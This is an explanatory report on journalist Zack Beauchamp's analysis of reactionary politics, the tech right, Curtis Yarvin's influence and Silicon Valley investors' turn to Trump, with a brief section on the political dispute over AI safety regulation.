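# Zack Beauchamp on the tech right, reactionary politics and AI

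## Who Zack Beauchamp is and what he writes about

Zack Beauchamp is an American journalist who writes about democracy and the political right, including its ideas. He is a senior correspondent at Vox, a US website that specializes in explaining the news, and the author of *The Reactionary Spirit* (2024), a book about the impulse to undermine democracy when it advances social equality. In the early 2020s a number of prominent technology founders and investors moved to the right, and several became allies of Donald Trump. Reporters who cover the American right must now also follow these people's politics and the argument over regulating artificial intelligence (AI), in which they have strong opinions and a good deal of money at stake.

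### Career

Beauchamp earned a degree in political science and philosophy at Brown University and a master's in international relations at the London School of Economics, according to Mountainfilm's *Zack Beauchamp*, an older film festival biography. Before Vox, he edited TP Ideas, the political thought section of the liberal news site ThinkProgress, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Zack Beauchamp*. He was writing for Vox by 2014; InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the company, cites an article of his from that year. He hosted *Worldly*, Vox's weekly foreign policy podcast, for a long time, and reported on democratic decline from Israel and Hungary with funding from the Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting.

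He also writes *On the Right*, a Vox newsletter about the American conservative movement. For the 2025–26 academic year, he was a Distinguished Visiting Fellow at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs. PublicAffairs published his book on July 16, 2024, and WNYC's *Zack Beauchamp*, the New York public radio station's list of his appearances, includes one to discuss it two days later. Perry World House's *Zack Beauchamp*, the center's page on him, wrongly dates the book to July 2025.

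James Murdoch took over Vox, Beauchamp's employer, and *New York* magazine in May 2026, as Noveck reported in *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’* (2026). In August the new management laid off four people at Vox to focus the site on fewer subjects, according to *August 2026, Vox cuts jobs in first restructuring since James Murdoch’s takeover* (2026), Agility PR's summary of a Reuters report. The summary doesn't name them. Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Zack Beauchamp*, lists him as a senior correspondent at Vox. He has probably kept his post, though the evidence is thin.

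### Coming to technology from politics

Beauchamp covers threats to democracy in the United States and abroad, right-wing populism, and political ideas, according to the biographies. None of them lists technology. His radio appearances fit the same description. He went on WNYC in November 2023 to discuss Israel and Gaza, in July 2024 to discuss his book, and in September 2025 to discuss whether Democrats should force a government shutdown. For a Vox series on America after Trump, he interviewed Vox co-founder Matthew Yglesias about Yglesias's 2015 prediction that American democracy was doomed.

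Much of this work consists of reading and arguing with people who write for small magazines and newsletters. *What Is the Glue Binding the New Right's Disparate Factions?* is a 2025 conversation between Beauchamp and Laura Field, a political theorist who wrote a book on the pro-Trump intellectuals known as the new right. In it, Beauchamp imagined a skeptic asking why anyone should care about quarrels on blogs and podcasts when the people with power, Trump above all, take no interest in ideas. Field replied that the quarrels trickle down through well-read men who shape what popular podcasters such as Joe Rogan think. Beauchamp went further, arguing that the right believes writing things down affects politics and is now proving itself correct. He cited these writers' influence on Vice President J.D. Vance and the rise of one of them, Michael Anton, to a senior position in the State Department.

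An appointment like Anton's shows that a polemicist can gain office, but it is weaker evidence that the polemics influenced policy, since presidents tend to hire intellectuals who already agree with them. Still, the argument explains why Beauchamp takes a blogger or an investor's manifesto seriously when another political reporter might ignore them.

Beauchamp judges such people by the standard of liberalism, which he describes in the same conversation as a system in which individuals hold rights they can assert against the state, and in which politics exists mainly so that people can pursue the life they choose. Liberalism in this sense has little to do with the Democratic Party. He told Field that every faction of the new right wants to demolish that system, each for its own reasons. A reporter with this standard will want to know what an AI investor thinks of elections, courts and a professional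 civil service before asking about the product. Technical questions, such as how dangerous AI systems are or whether a particular rule would make them safer, need expertise that Beauchamp's training and beat don't provide.

A mostly critical reviewer in American Affairs, a conservative-leaning policy journal, wrote that Beauchamp's *The Reactionary Spirit* has some of Vox's accessibility but also its often cursory treatment of subjects. The same reviewer praised Beauchamp for not leaning on the word "fascism", which other writers on Trump have profited from using. That restraint is useful in writing about technology billionaires, whose views vary widely.

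### The tech right

The usual name for these founders and investors is the "tech right". According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), the term seems to come from a 2023 essay by Richard Hanania, a political commentator who publishes on Substack. Hanania wanted to replace TESCREAL, an awkward acronym that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had coined for seven overlapping movements popular in the technology world, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Hanania was a sympathizer, and wrote in *Understanding the Tech Right* that the ideology, as its critics describe it, was not far from his own worldview.

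Hanania defines the tech right by whether people accept inequality and whether they welcome change. In his simplified picture, conservatives accept inequality and resist change, while liberals reject inequality and welcome change. The tech right accepts inequality and welcomes change, and most of its other positions follow from that combination. It favors free markets, but unlike strict libertarians it will spend public money on science and advanced technology. It wants tough policing and opposes affirmative action and diversity programs, the latter partly because it believes heredity strongly influences how individuals and groups fare. Hanania treats that belief as established science, but the claim about groups is heavily disputed.

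This puts the tech right at odds with the conservatives it votes with on several subjects. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had come out in favor of legal immigration and of euthanasia for adults. Religious conservatives see falling birth rates as a reason to return to tradition, while the tech right looks to IVF and to drugs that might delay menopause. Hanania recalled trying to persuade a friend in biotechnology that conservatives were more likely than liberals to shut down the friend's work, citing their record on stem cells and gene editing. The friend disagreed and kept inventing ways liberals might ban the work in the name of equity. Hanania concluded from encounters like this that the alliance would hold for some time, because its members had come to identify with the conservative side and talked themselves out of their differences with it.

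Four men appear in nearly every account of the tech right: Musk; Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of right-wing causes in Silicon Valley; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who published a manifesto for unhindered technological progress in 2023; and David Sacks, an investor and another PayPal veteran. When Hanania wrote, Sacks and Musk were supporting Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, for president, but by the 2024 campaign, according to RealClearBooks, Musk, Sacks and Andreessen were all supporting Trump.

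Hanania also argued that conservatives do better to have a few rich men on their side than to win over intellectuals, and he began the essay with Musk's purchase of Twitter as evidence. That claim is in tension with Beauchamp's work, because Beauchamp looks for the cause of political change in what people write. Part of the cause may be simpler in the case of the tech right, whose members can buy the platform where everyone else writes.

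None of this describes the technology industry as a whole. Silicon Valley has sent 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since 2000, according to RealClearBooks. Hanania himself wrote that the vast majority of employees' donations went to Democrats, while chief executives and corporate political committees were more evenly divided. In 2024 a writer in The New York Review of Books judged that Trump's supporters were a minority even among technology executives and investors, and noted that eight of the top twenty contributors to Joe Biden's campaign before he withdrew came from Silicon Valley. Donations are an imperfect guide, because most employees of any company give nothing, and figures that go back to 2000 can hide a recent shift. But the evidence is consistent. Most technology workers who show a preference have remained Democrats, and "tech right" refers to a set of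 owners, investors and writers.

The term "tech right" is loose even as a name for those people. In early 2025 Jasmine Sun, who writes the newsletter jasmi.news, complained that liberal and left-wing commentators used it for almost any founder with an opinion. Sun's example was the quarrel on the right over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Sun thought many of the loudest defenders of the visas would call themselves Democrats or independents, and some had probably voted for Kamala Harris, yet critics on the left counted them as tech right because they were bosses. Sun preferred the term "progress coalition" for a group that spans both parties and agrees on little beyond faster innovation.

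Sun also collected definitions from right-wing writers. The one closest to Beauchamp's concerns describes a "right-wing progressive", who believes the purpose of the state, and of civilization generally, is to produce as much progress as possible. Such a person will support a free market if that brings progress fastest, or an enlightened dictatorship if that would do better, and values democracy only as a means to progress. The label "tech right" does not establish whether Musk or Andreessen thinks this way, because by most definitions it can also cover someone who wants lower taxes and faster drug approvals but has no wish to get rid of elections.

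### AI safety

AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including people losing control of it. Its supporters generally want developers to test powerful systems and accept outside oversight, and some want development to slow down. Opponents argue that such rules would hold back a useful technology and let China get ahead. Nearly all the big American AI companies have used this argument to justify their pace, according to *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI’s deal* (2026), a Vox article by one of Beauchamp's colleagues.

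The dispute is within the right as well as between the parties. A writer in NonZero Newsletter described how Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, had joined the AI safety movement, opposing the libertarian technology investors who entered Trump's coalition during the 2024 campaign. The writer traced the split to an old tension between conservatives who trust markets and those who distrust rapid change, and thought it could keep Vance from winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Corbin Barthold describes a similar split in *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, between a tech right that champions growth and discovery and a populist right that cares about heritage.

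The tech right was also divided about AI from the start. Hanania reported in 2023 that some of its members thought the "AI doomers", who warn of catastrophe, had a good argument, although the same members tended to dismiss warnings about climate change and misinformation. So we can't reliably infer someone's view of AI regulation from their place on the tech right, or their view of democracy from their opposition to regulation.

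### His writing on technology

Technology appears to be a small part of Beauchamp's output, and AI a smaller part still. Other people have covered AI at Vox. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) reports that Bryan Walsh, an editor in the Future Perfect section, covered it there until August 2026, when he left for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Beauchamp also did not write the March 2026 article on OpenAI and the Pentagon. Readers can easily mistake the opinions of Vox or his colleagues for his own.

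When Beauchamp writes about technology, he approaches it through someone's politics. In July 2024, at the time of the Republican convention, he wrote for Vox about an encounter with Vance, then a senator from Ohio. The link to technology is that Vance had been a venture capitalist before he entered politics. Digby's Blog (2024) picked up the article under a heading about incompatibility with democracy. *The Reactionary Spirit*, which came out the same month, is about opposition to democracy in general.

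The conversation with Field followed in 2025, and Vox published a version of it as *The “weirdos” shaping Trump’s second term*. Field divides the new right into three main camps. The Claremonters revere the American founding and believe that liberals have betrayed it. The postliberals are mostly Catholic thinkers who want the state to shape morals. The National Conservatives are a looser group formed around the idea of the nation. A hard right of open extremists exists alongside all three. Technology investors have no camp in this scheme, and it is not obvious which of the three would accept them. Postliberals want more government in the economy and much more in private life, a program Andreessen would probably strongly dislike.

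Beauchamp's article *The right debates just how weird their authoritarianism should be* (September 3, 2025) is closer to this report's subject. It covers a two-hour video discussion among four writers, hosted by the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative educational organization. One was Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whose case against democracy has found readers in Silicon Valley. Beauchamp calls him a "tech monarchist" and says his ideas helped inspire DOGE, the cost-cutting operation that Musk led inside the federal government.

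In the video, Yarvin repeatedly recommended that Americans learn from Louis XIV and Napoleon. The other three, the postliberal theorist Patrick Deneen, the activist Christopher Rufo and the journalist Christopher Caldwell, disagreed and held that the existing system would be good enough if it moved further right. Beauchamp thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed, because all four praised Trump's concentration of power in the presidency, wanted more of it, and brushed aside worries about whether it was legal. Beauchamp thought Yarvin's talk of kings gave the others something to oppose while they indulged their own radicalism.

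## The argument of The Reactionary Spirit

Beauchamp's judgment of those four writers follows from a theory he had published a year earlier. In *The Reactionary Spirit* he describes an antidemocratic politics that arises in countries that already have elections and parliaments, in reaction to what those institutions do. Reactionaries think democracy so dangerous to the existing social order that they try to weaken or abolish it, by anything from ordinary legislation to a coup. *A Fundamentally Anti-Democratic Tradition*, a friendly review in Liberal Currents, quotes this definition in full. *Defending Democracy* (Voegeli 2024), a hostile essay in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a shorter one, the belief that people may be "right and maybe even righteous" to bring down a democracy that endangers established hierarchies, whether of wealth, race, class, gender, religion or caste.

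Ordinary conservatives dislike much of the same change, but when they lose they accept defeat and try again. In WNYC's *Democracy's 'Shadow'*, a radio interview from July 2024, Beauchamp applied this distinction even to the far right. He disagrees with nearly everything France's National Rally wants, but he considers it extreme but still democratic because it had just accepted a surprise defeat in parliamentary elections. He was harsher on Germany's AfD, some of whose members, he said, had joined a plot to overthrow the government. He gives the most weight to what a party has done in office, because almost all parties praise democracy in speeches.

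He also declines to call the phenomenon populism. In *The Reactionary Bind*, a review for the journal Democracy, the historian Phillips-Fein agrees, since left-wing populists such as Bernie Sanders want more equality and don't oppose elections. Beauchamp says left-wing authoritarians have the opposite grievance and seize power because they think society has changed too little.

Beauchamp told The Lever, an investigative news outlet, that fascists said openly that elections were bad, whereas today's reactionaries claim to respect them. This last distinction is less firm than the others. The definition doesn't require reactionaries to pretend to respect elections, and the Nazis were reacting to a democracy. Fascism looks like an older form of the same impulse, and Beauchamp comes close to conceding this when he says that the impulse is perennial and only the democratic language is new.

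### Equality against hierarchy

The argument starts from a contradiction that Beauchamp finds in every democracy, which he explained to the editor Shikha Dalmia in *Are America's Reactionary and Democratic Spirits in a Global Duel?*, a 2024 podcast from The UnPopulist. In principle, nobody in a democracy has a natural right to rule anybody else, yet every society that adopts democracy has social ranks. People near the bottom notice this, and democracy gives them the means to challenge it.

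Beauchamp's main American example is Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation that white Southerners built in the decades after the Civil War. When slavery ended, Black Southerners began to claim political power, which threatened a racial order older than the United States.

In the Washington Examiner's *This is what democracy looks like* (2025), the philosopher Oliver Traldi rejects this starting point, arguing that universal equality isn't the basis of democracy. He sees democracy as a procedure for deciding who rules, which voters may use to choose less equality. His example is *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Beauchamp credits Democrats with linking abortion and democracy in that year's elections, but Traldi argues that the ruling gave voters more say over abortion.

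Dalmia put a friendlier version of this objection to Beauchamp, asking why he defends democracy when it is liberalism that is under attack. A majority can vote away a minority's property, after all. Beauchamp replied that some rights are part of democracy itself. A majority that ends free speech or rigs the electoral rules takes away the public's power to replace it. On WNYC he compared this to climbing a ladder and then pulling it up. The reply works well for speech, assembly and fair elections but much less well for abortion or school curricula, and Beauchamp admitted to Dalmia that the lines can get fuzzy. So Traldi's objection still applies to a good part of the social change Beauchamp has in mind.

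A democracy has to decide who belongs to it, and Voegeli objects that a belief in equality with no limits will eventually condemn even the difference between citizens and foreigners. Beauchamp's book credits Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party, with seeing that universal rights are hard to reconcile with limited citizenship. Voegeli says the book then drops the subject and treats every misgiving about immigration as bigotry. The second charge is too strong, since Beauchamp has said that the National Rally can campaign against immigration and remain democratic. But he hasn't said how a democracy should decide who gets in.

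He also hasn't really answered Voegeli's wider point, that democracy depends on shared habits and loyalties which its defenders neglect. He came closest when he told The Lever that Canada adopted multiculturalism as its national identity after a period of violent conflict over Quebec, and that this has protected it against reactionary politics. He also said that other countries probably couldn't copy it.

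### Why people choose hierarchy

Beauchamp argues that people who support a hierarchy under threat have two options. They can fight the change by democratic means and live with the result, or they can decide that the hierarchy matters more than democracy. White Southerners chose the second option and stopped Black citizens and many poor whites from voting.

Beauchamp said on WNYC that many people defend hierarchy on principle, so his argument covers more than the privileged protecting their privileges. He gave Vance as an example of someone who sincerely believes the present system harms Americans, but who defines "Americans" narrowly. Some of these supporters even lose money by defending hierarchy. Beauchamp cites a study of poor Brahmins, members of one of India's highest castes, in the early 1990s. When identity was prominent in an election, they leaned toward the Hindu nationalist BJP,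 although its rival's redistribution plans would have helped them more.

He thinks status generally moves these voters more than money does. He told Dalmia that many studies since 2016 have found that personal income has little or no effect on support for Trump, while race, education and region matter much more. One study that adjusted for local prices found that Trump's most likely supporters were people who were rich compared with their neighbors. Another found that rural Americans who resented the distribution of resources were less likely than other rural people to vote for Trump, while those who felt culturally excluded were more likely to. Beauchamp adds that the economies of Israel and India have grown quickly since the 1980s and 1990s, so their reactionaries can't be people who lost out from globalization. This is the weakest of his arguments, since many people can be left behind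 in a growing economy.

Dalmia suggested another cause, that the American left had pushed too hard and used illiberal methods. Beauchamp agreed that some anti-racism training had bred hostility to its own cause. But the same politics has appeared in countries where nothing like this happened, so he doubts it can be the main explanation.

Phillips-Fein's main objection is that Beauchamp attributes the reactionary spirit to anxiety about change and hardly mentions the people who organize it. Phillips-Fein points to the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s and the conservative movement after the Second World War, whose activists recruited followers and turned scattered grievances into a program. Beauchamp also says little about what the very rich might gain from limiting democracy, although he mentions donors such as Sheldon and Miriam Adelson.

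He has since answered part of this. He told The Lever that inequality concentrates money among people with a lot to lose from change, and that they become the main funders of reactionary movements. By November 2026 he had left Vox to start Public Reason, a publication about politics and ideas (Beauchamp and Yglesias, 2026, *Public Reason's launch video*). Its opening post, *Introducing Public Reason* (Beauchamp, 2026), argues that we can't understand the crisis of democracy without treating intellectuals "as agents of political change". That adds the people who supply the ideas to his account, but he still needs to say more about organizers and donors.

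### The democratic disguise

A candidate who promises to end democracy will probably lose in a country where most people believe in it. Beauchamp describes three ways reactionaries get around this problem, which Liberal Currents quotes from the book. They pass technical measures that few citizens notice or understand. They set ethnic and religious groups against each other so that their own supporters overlook the damage to democracy. They also say that they are attacking only liberalism, not democracy. Beauchamp sees in this last tactic the direct or indirect influence of Schmitt's idea that democracy belongs to the "real" people, a group that excludes opponents.

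The Jim Crow states kept their elections, constitutions and nominal equality before the law, and their leaders claimed to be protecting democracy from subversion. In practice, nobody could vote the Democratic Party out. Officials also kept Northern Black newspapers out. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call this sort of system competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties can run but the ruling party has tilted the rules so far that they have little chance. Beauchamp thinks the South built one of the first effective versions, though he acknowledges that scholars disagree.

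Before the Civil War, slavery's defenders disguised their views less than Beauchamp's argument requires. Liberal Currents describes how they came to proclaim human inequality openly. Their leading theorist, John C. Calhoun, borrowed the language of the American founders but wanted to protect the slaveholding minority from the majority.

Voegeli doubts that there is a disguise. Nationalist conservatives don't see themselves as enemies of democracy; they want elected officials to take power back from unaccountable experts. Voegeli faults Beauchamp for claiming to expose their hidden agenda without first describing the one they believe in. Traldi makes a similar argument about Schedule F, Trump's first-term order stripping job protections from tens of thousands of civil servants. Beauchamp calls it a grave threat, but Traldi thinks it would make the bureaucracy more responsive to voters.

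Beauchamp now allows that some would-be authoritarians believe their own arguments. If they do, "disguise" is the wrong word for what they are doing. He can still use the ladder as a test, because a party that uses office to make itself impossible to remove is acting undemocratically whatever it believes. But firing civil servants doesn't obviously fail that test.

### Hungary, Israel and India

In interviews, Beauchamp makes a narrower claim than the book's subtitle, which says that an American tradition "swept the world". He says that every democracy produces its own reactionaries, and that only the practice of disguising their politics as democratic is American. Even that practice, he argues, spread mostly by what biologists call convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same feature under similar pressures. He doesn't think Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until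 2026, studied the history of the American South and copied it.

There are some direct links. Phillips-Fein recounts from the book that American consultants recommended by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, helped Orbán turn the financier George Soros into a national enemy. But if other countries mostly found these methods for themselves, the fact that Americans found them first explains very little.

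Hungary is the only country in the book where Beauchamp thought reactionaries had won outright. Orbán's targets were immigrants, Soros and LGBT people. His government controlled almost all the media and ran the election administration. It limited what parties could spend on advertising but exempted its own public announcements, which matched the ruling party's message. Beauchamp says Orbán's side outspent all the other parties by seven to one when official billboards are counted. He regards Orbán as a cynic who changed enemies whenever it suited him, which would mean that Orbán was using his voters' attachment to hierarchy rather than acting on his own.

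In Israel, the hierarchy is Jewish control of the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. Beauchamp told The Lever that in the 1990s the courts and the peace process were moving the country toward equal citizenship. When the peace process failed, the right could say that only Jewish dominance would keep Jews safe. In India, the hierarchy is mainly Hindus over Muslims, and upper castes over lower ones. Hindu nationalism fell into disgrace after one of its followers killed Mahatma Gandhi, and recovered only after Indira Gandhi, a prime minister from the rival Congress party, ruled by emergency decree in the 1970s. Its current leader, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, calls India the mother of democracy while casting Muslims as invaders.

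American Affairs' *Democracy's Demons* argues that most of what Beauchamp describes is nationalism and has little to do with preserving hierarchy. Modi, who is not from a higher caste, hasn't tried to uphold caste, India's most obvious hierarchy. Beauchamp casts Israel's Supreme Court as democracy's defender, though courts that strike down laws are not usually thought of as democratic institutions. Beauchamp could reply that rule by Hindus over Muslims is a hierarchy too. But by that standard, almost any nationalism that favors a majority would count as defending hierarchy, and the theory would lose much of its precision.

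Voegeli's sharper complaint is that the theory can't be proved wrong. Under it, he says, if an accused authoritarian wins an election, that proves he rigged it, and if he loses, the people saw through him. Beauchamp emphasizes that Orbán's party won large parliamentary majorities in 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote. Voegeli answers that the party won 54 percent in 2022, and that Britain's Labour Party took 63 percent of the seats in 2024 with 34 percent of the vote.

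The complaint goes too far. Beauchamp deeply disliked Trump's victory in 2016, but he told Dalmia that American election administration was still mostly nonpartisan. He also made a testable prediction about Hungary, which turned out to be wrong. In 2024 he said that Orbán losing office was "unthinkable under current circumstances", and he suspected the government would rig the vote further if defeat looked likely. In April 2026 Péter Magyar, a former Orbán loyalist, won in a landslide, and Orbán conceded unexpectedly early, as Laczó (2026) noted. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that Magyar overcame the system Orbán had rigged and then turned it against him. This is the kind of explanation Voegeli was mocking, but it may well be correct.

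### How reactionaries lose

Beauchamp's last full chapter argues that reactionary politicians' pretense of supporting democracy is also a weakness, because opponents can point to specific things they have done to damage it. People who agree on little else can then unite against them. In Brazil's 2022 election, a center-right candidate backed the left-wing Lula against President Jair Bolsonaro, and in France in 2024, the left and center withdrew candidates to avoid splitting the vote against the National Rally. Reactionaries also overreach. In 2023, Netanyahu's plan to weaken the courts set off the largest protests in Israeli history, and almost none of the plan survived.

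He takes the underlying idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a free society could be stable if people with very different beliefs each found their own reasons to support the same basic values. Beauchamp thinks support for democracy is one of those values in many countries. Phillips-Fein finds this too hopeful. Beauchamp expects the ordinary wish for a job and a settled family life to outlast angry politics, but the same wish can lead people to cooperate with an entrenched regime.

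His advice to campaigners has a mixed record. He told WNYC that talking only about the cost of living was a mistake, and that economic issues work better when voters also believe democracy is at stake. In the 2022 midterms, candidates for governor and secretary of state who had embraced Trump's false claims about the 2020 election lost in competitive states, and he thinks those claims were part of the reason. But Kamala Harris lost in 2024 after saying that democracy was on the ballot. Magyar campaigned on Hungary's economy, government corruption and getting rid of Orbán, according to Michigan Public (2026). Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) concludes that populists can be beaten when economic worries drown out their grand narratives. That is close to the strategy Beauchamp warned against, but corruption is partly a complaint about how a country is governed, so the Hungarian result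 doesn't settle whether his advice is right. Beauchamp's *How liberalism got so boring* (2026) attributes the Democrats' wide victory in the 2026 midterms mostly to voters hating Trump.

### The book and Silicon Valley

None of the book's seven chapters is about Silicon Valley. The Liberal Currents review mentions Peter Thiel and Curtis Yarvin, but there the reviewer is adding to Beauchamp's argument. The book may mention technology founders in passing, but nothing shows that it applies its theory to them, so applying the theory to the tech right extends it.

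Beauchamp has encouraged that extension himself. Two days after publication he traced Vance's plan to purge the civil service to Yarvin's influence, and in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (2026) he calls the blogger the tech right's prophet. But the fit is far from perfect. His evidence that status matters more than money comes from voters, so it can't explain why a billionaire backs a candidate. Most founders have no record in government for him to judge. The tech right, as Hanania described it, also welcomes change, while Beauchamp's reactionaries want to stop it. And Yarvin says outright that America needs a monarch, without the disguise Beauchamp describes.

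## Curtis Yarvin and Silicon Valley's turn to Trump

Yarvin, a programmer born in 1973, started a blog in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction, the school of thought that grew up around the blog, holds that democracy has failed and that one person should rule instead. Beauchamp sees Yarvin's influence in both DOGE and Vance's plans for the civil service. In his September 2025 article, Beauchamp counts all four speakers in the video discussion as defining figures in Trump's coalition, although only Caldwell could claim real influence before Trump.

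### A country run like a company

Yarvin thinks elected politicians have very little power. In his account, universities and the press decide which opinions are respectable, and a permanent civil service turns those opinions into policy. He calls the universities and the press "the Cathedral" because they work like an established church with nobody in charge. He thinks conservatives gain little by winning elections because elections can't dislodge these institutions.

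In his early posts, Yarvin proposed replacing the state with a joint-stock company. Shareholders would own the territory and take its tax revenue as profit. They would appoint a chief executive with complete authority over everyone living there, and could dismiss one who lost them money. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave. Yarvin imagined thousands of these small states competing for taxpayers, and reasoned that an owner who profits from a safe, prosperous city has no motive to terrorize it. He suggested giving shareholders cryptographic keys that could disable the army's weapons, so that the executive could not turn the army on them.

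The owner has a motive to protect residents only if they bring in money, as Yarvin himself noticed. The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* recounts that in 2008 he suggested turning people who were "not productive" into biodiesel for San Francisco's buses. He immediately said he was kidding, then proposed shutting them in solitary cells with virtual reality to occupy them. Yarvin's residents have none of the individual rights that Beauchamp puts at the center of liberalism, and those too poor or too ill to move elsewhere have no protection.

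Andrew Prokop, then Beauchamp's colleague, profiled Yarvin for Vox in 2022. In a passage quoted in Bucks County Beacon's *JD Vance-Peter Thiel-Curtis Yarvin 2024*, Prokop wrote that Yarvin has probably spent more time than anyone else working out how to topple and replace the existing government. Yarvin thinks gradual reform is bound to fail, and he wants a "startup guy" like Napoleon or Lenin to seize absolute power, dismantle the old regime and build a new one. An early step is RAGE, or "Retire All Government Employees". Haynes explained in the Spectator that the plan involves paying the employees off handsomely before sending them away.

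### Yarvin and Vance

The evidence for Yarvin's influence on Vance is unusually direct, because Vance mentioned him by name on a podcast in 2021. Vance also predicted there that Trump would run again in 2024, and advised him to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, replace them with "our people", and defy the courts if they tried to stop him. Blake Masters, who like Vance ran for the Senate in 2022 with Peter Thiel's backing, went further. According to Haynes, when asked how Republicans could gain real power instead of merely holding office, Masters answered with RAGE, crediting a friend.

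Investors who read Yarvin also did much to advance Vance's career. Vance once worked for Thiel, who spent $15 million supporting his Senate campaign, and both Thiel and Marc Andreessen invested in Vance's venture capital fund. The Nation (2024) wrote that the technology industry's right wing saw Vance as one of its own. In the week Trump chose him, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced on a podcast that they would donate in support of Trump, and David Sacks spoke at the Republican convention.

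But Vance could have come to support a purge of the civil service without Yarvin. Trump signed the Schedule F order in October 2020, almost a year before the podcast, and conservatives had complained about unelected bureaucrats for decades before that. Yarvin seems to have given Vance a bolder version of what his party already wanted, and the boldest part was the advice about the courts.

Vance has other influences as well. Beauchamp's 2025 article names Patrick Deneen, not Yarvin, as a major one, and Vance has called himself a member of the "postliberal right". Deneen wants a government that makes citizens virtuous, while the executive in Yarvin's early scheme only has to make a profit. Nobody can consistently follow both men, though both see the universities and the bureaucracy as enemies.

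Beauchamp suggested a reason for this appetite in his conversation with Laura Field. He said he has to fact-check everything when he reads new right writers, because they make sweeping claims without the restraint of peer review. He thinks this freedom also makes them exciting, and that this is why "ideas-hungry" politicians such as Vance latch onto them. A politician like that may borrow from several writers without being anyone's disciple. Josh McLaurin, a Georgia Democrat who was Vance's law school roommate, thinks the constant in Vance's politics is anger. If McLaurin is right, Vance was looking for theories that justified contempt for his opponents, and Yarvin offered one.

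### Inspiration or permission

Beauchamp's claim about DOGE is harder to establish. The best evidence is a Washington Post report, carried by The Spokesman-Review, in which an unnamed DOGE adviser said that the media, universities and government had formed an alliance to capture the state for their own ends, and that the aim was to "lessen the power of the cathedral". The adviser had plainly absorbed Yarvin's theory as well as his vocabulary, but it is unclear how many others involved had.

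Yarvin himself disowned the result, telling the Post that DOGE was like an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to perform Wagner. Kofman's New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America*, reports that he dismissed Trump's second term as a "vibes coup" and expected a backlash unless a full autocratic takeover followed. His complaint makes sense on his own terms, because he wanted someone to replace the government, and DOGE fired people and canceled contracts inside a government that still had a Congress, courts and elections. The administration did offer employees months of pay to resign, which looks a little like RAGE, but private companies also offer buyouts when they want to shrink.

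The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* credits Yarvin with helping to build a "permission structure" that let startup founders and investors support Trump, meaning a set of reasons that makes a choice respectable to people already tempted by it. A founder who disliked the Democrats but thought Trump vulgar could find in Yarvin the argument that the whole system was rotten and that backing a disruptive outsider was the intelligent response. The Bulwark also describes him as carrying radical libertarian and authoritarian ideas to investors and activists. Yarvin told The New York Times that his ideas circulate mostly through young political staffers who spend their lives online.

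The Bulwark doesn't deny that Yarvin's ideas spread, but it suggests that he influenced investors less by converting them than by making them comfortable. Beauchamp thought Yarvin did much the same for the other three men in the video discussion. The claim that Yarvin inspired DOGE is stronger, and it rests mainly on a resemblance and a borrowed word. Beauchamp later called Yarvin the tech right's prophet, which fits better if the word means someone people like to quote. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* had already given him that title in 2022.

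### Why the investors moved

If Yarvin mostly gave the investors permission, they must have had their own reasons for turning to Trump. Some of them may have opposed democracy for years. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. *‘Nerd Reich’ Author Exposes What Far-Right Tech Bosses Actually Want* (Thakker, 2026) quotes 2010 remarks in which Thiel said that people with his views were too small a minority ever to win an election. He thought they might change the world anyway by inventing things, because "technology is this incredible alternative to politics". Gil Durán, the journalist Thakker interviewed, takes such statements as evidence that the turn to Trump was more than drift or passing resentment.

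Durán has a good case about Thiel, who supported Trump in 2016, but a weaker one about almost everybody else. In 2020 Elon Musk gave the maximum to a few politicians of both parties and nothing to either presidential candidate, according to The New Republic's *Silicon Valley’s Selfish Embrace of Trump*. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, joined a protest against Trump's travel ban in January 2017 and attended Trump's second inauguration eight years later. Eric Levitz recalled the contrast in Vox's *How Democrats alienated Big Tech*, but wrote only that such men had "apparently" warmed to Trump. Something must have changed in the intervening years, at least for these men.

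Business interest explains the timing better. Joe Biden's administration enforced antitrust law more aggressively, supported unions, proposed a tax on the wealth of the super-rich and was hostile to much of the cryptocurrency industry. The Argument, a liberal magazine, attributes a version of this account to Jasmine Sun, Kelsey Piper and Noah Smith. In their telling, Democrats drove away socially liberal people with a libertarian temperament by giving up on markets and competent government. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026) reviews a book by Jacob Silverman whose explanation combines crypto ambitions, libertarian beliefs and anger over the culture war.

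But self-interest alone doesn't explain the turn, because plenty of rich people in the industry faced the same taxes and regulators and kept giving to Democrats. It also doesn't explain how strongly some of the converts felt. Literary Hub's *When (and Why) Exactly Did Elon Musk Make His Hard Turn* accepts that Musk had material motives, including the wealth tax and the unions, but adds that he came to see what he called the "woke mind virus" as a threat to civilization like the one he had once expected from AI.

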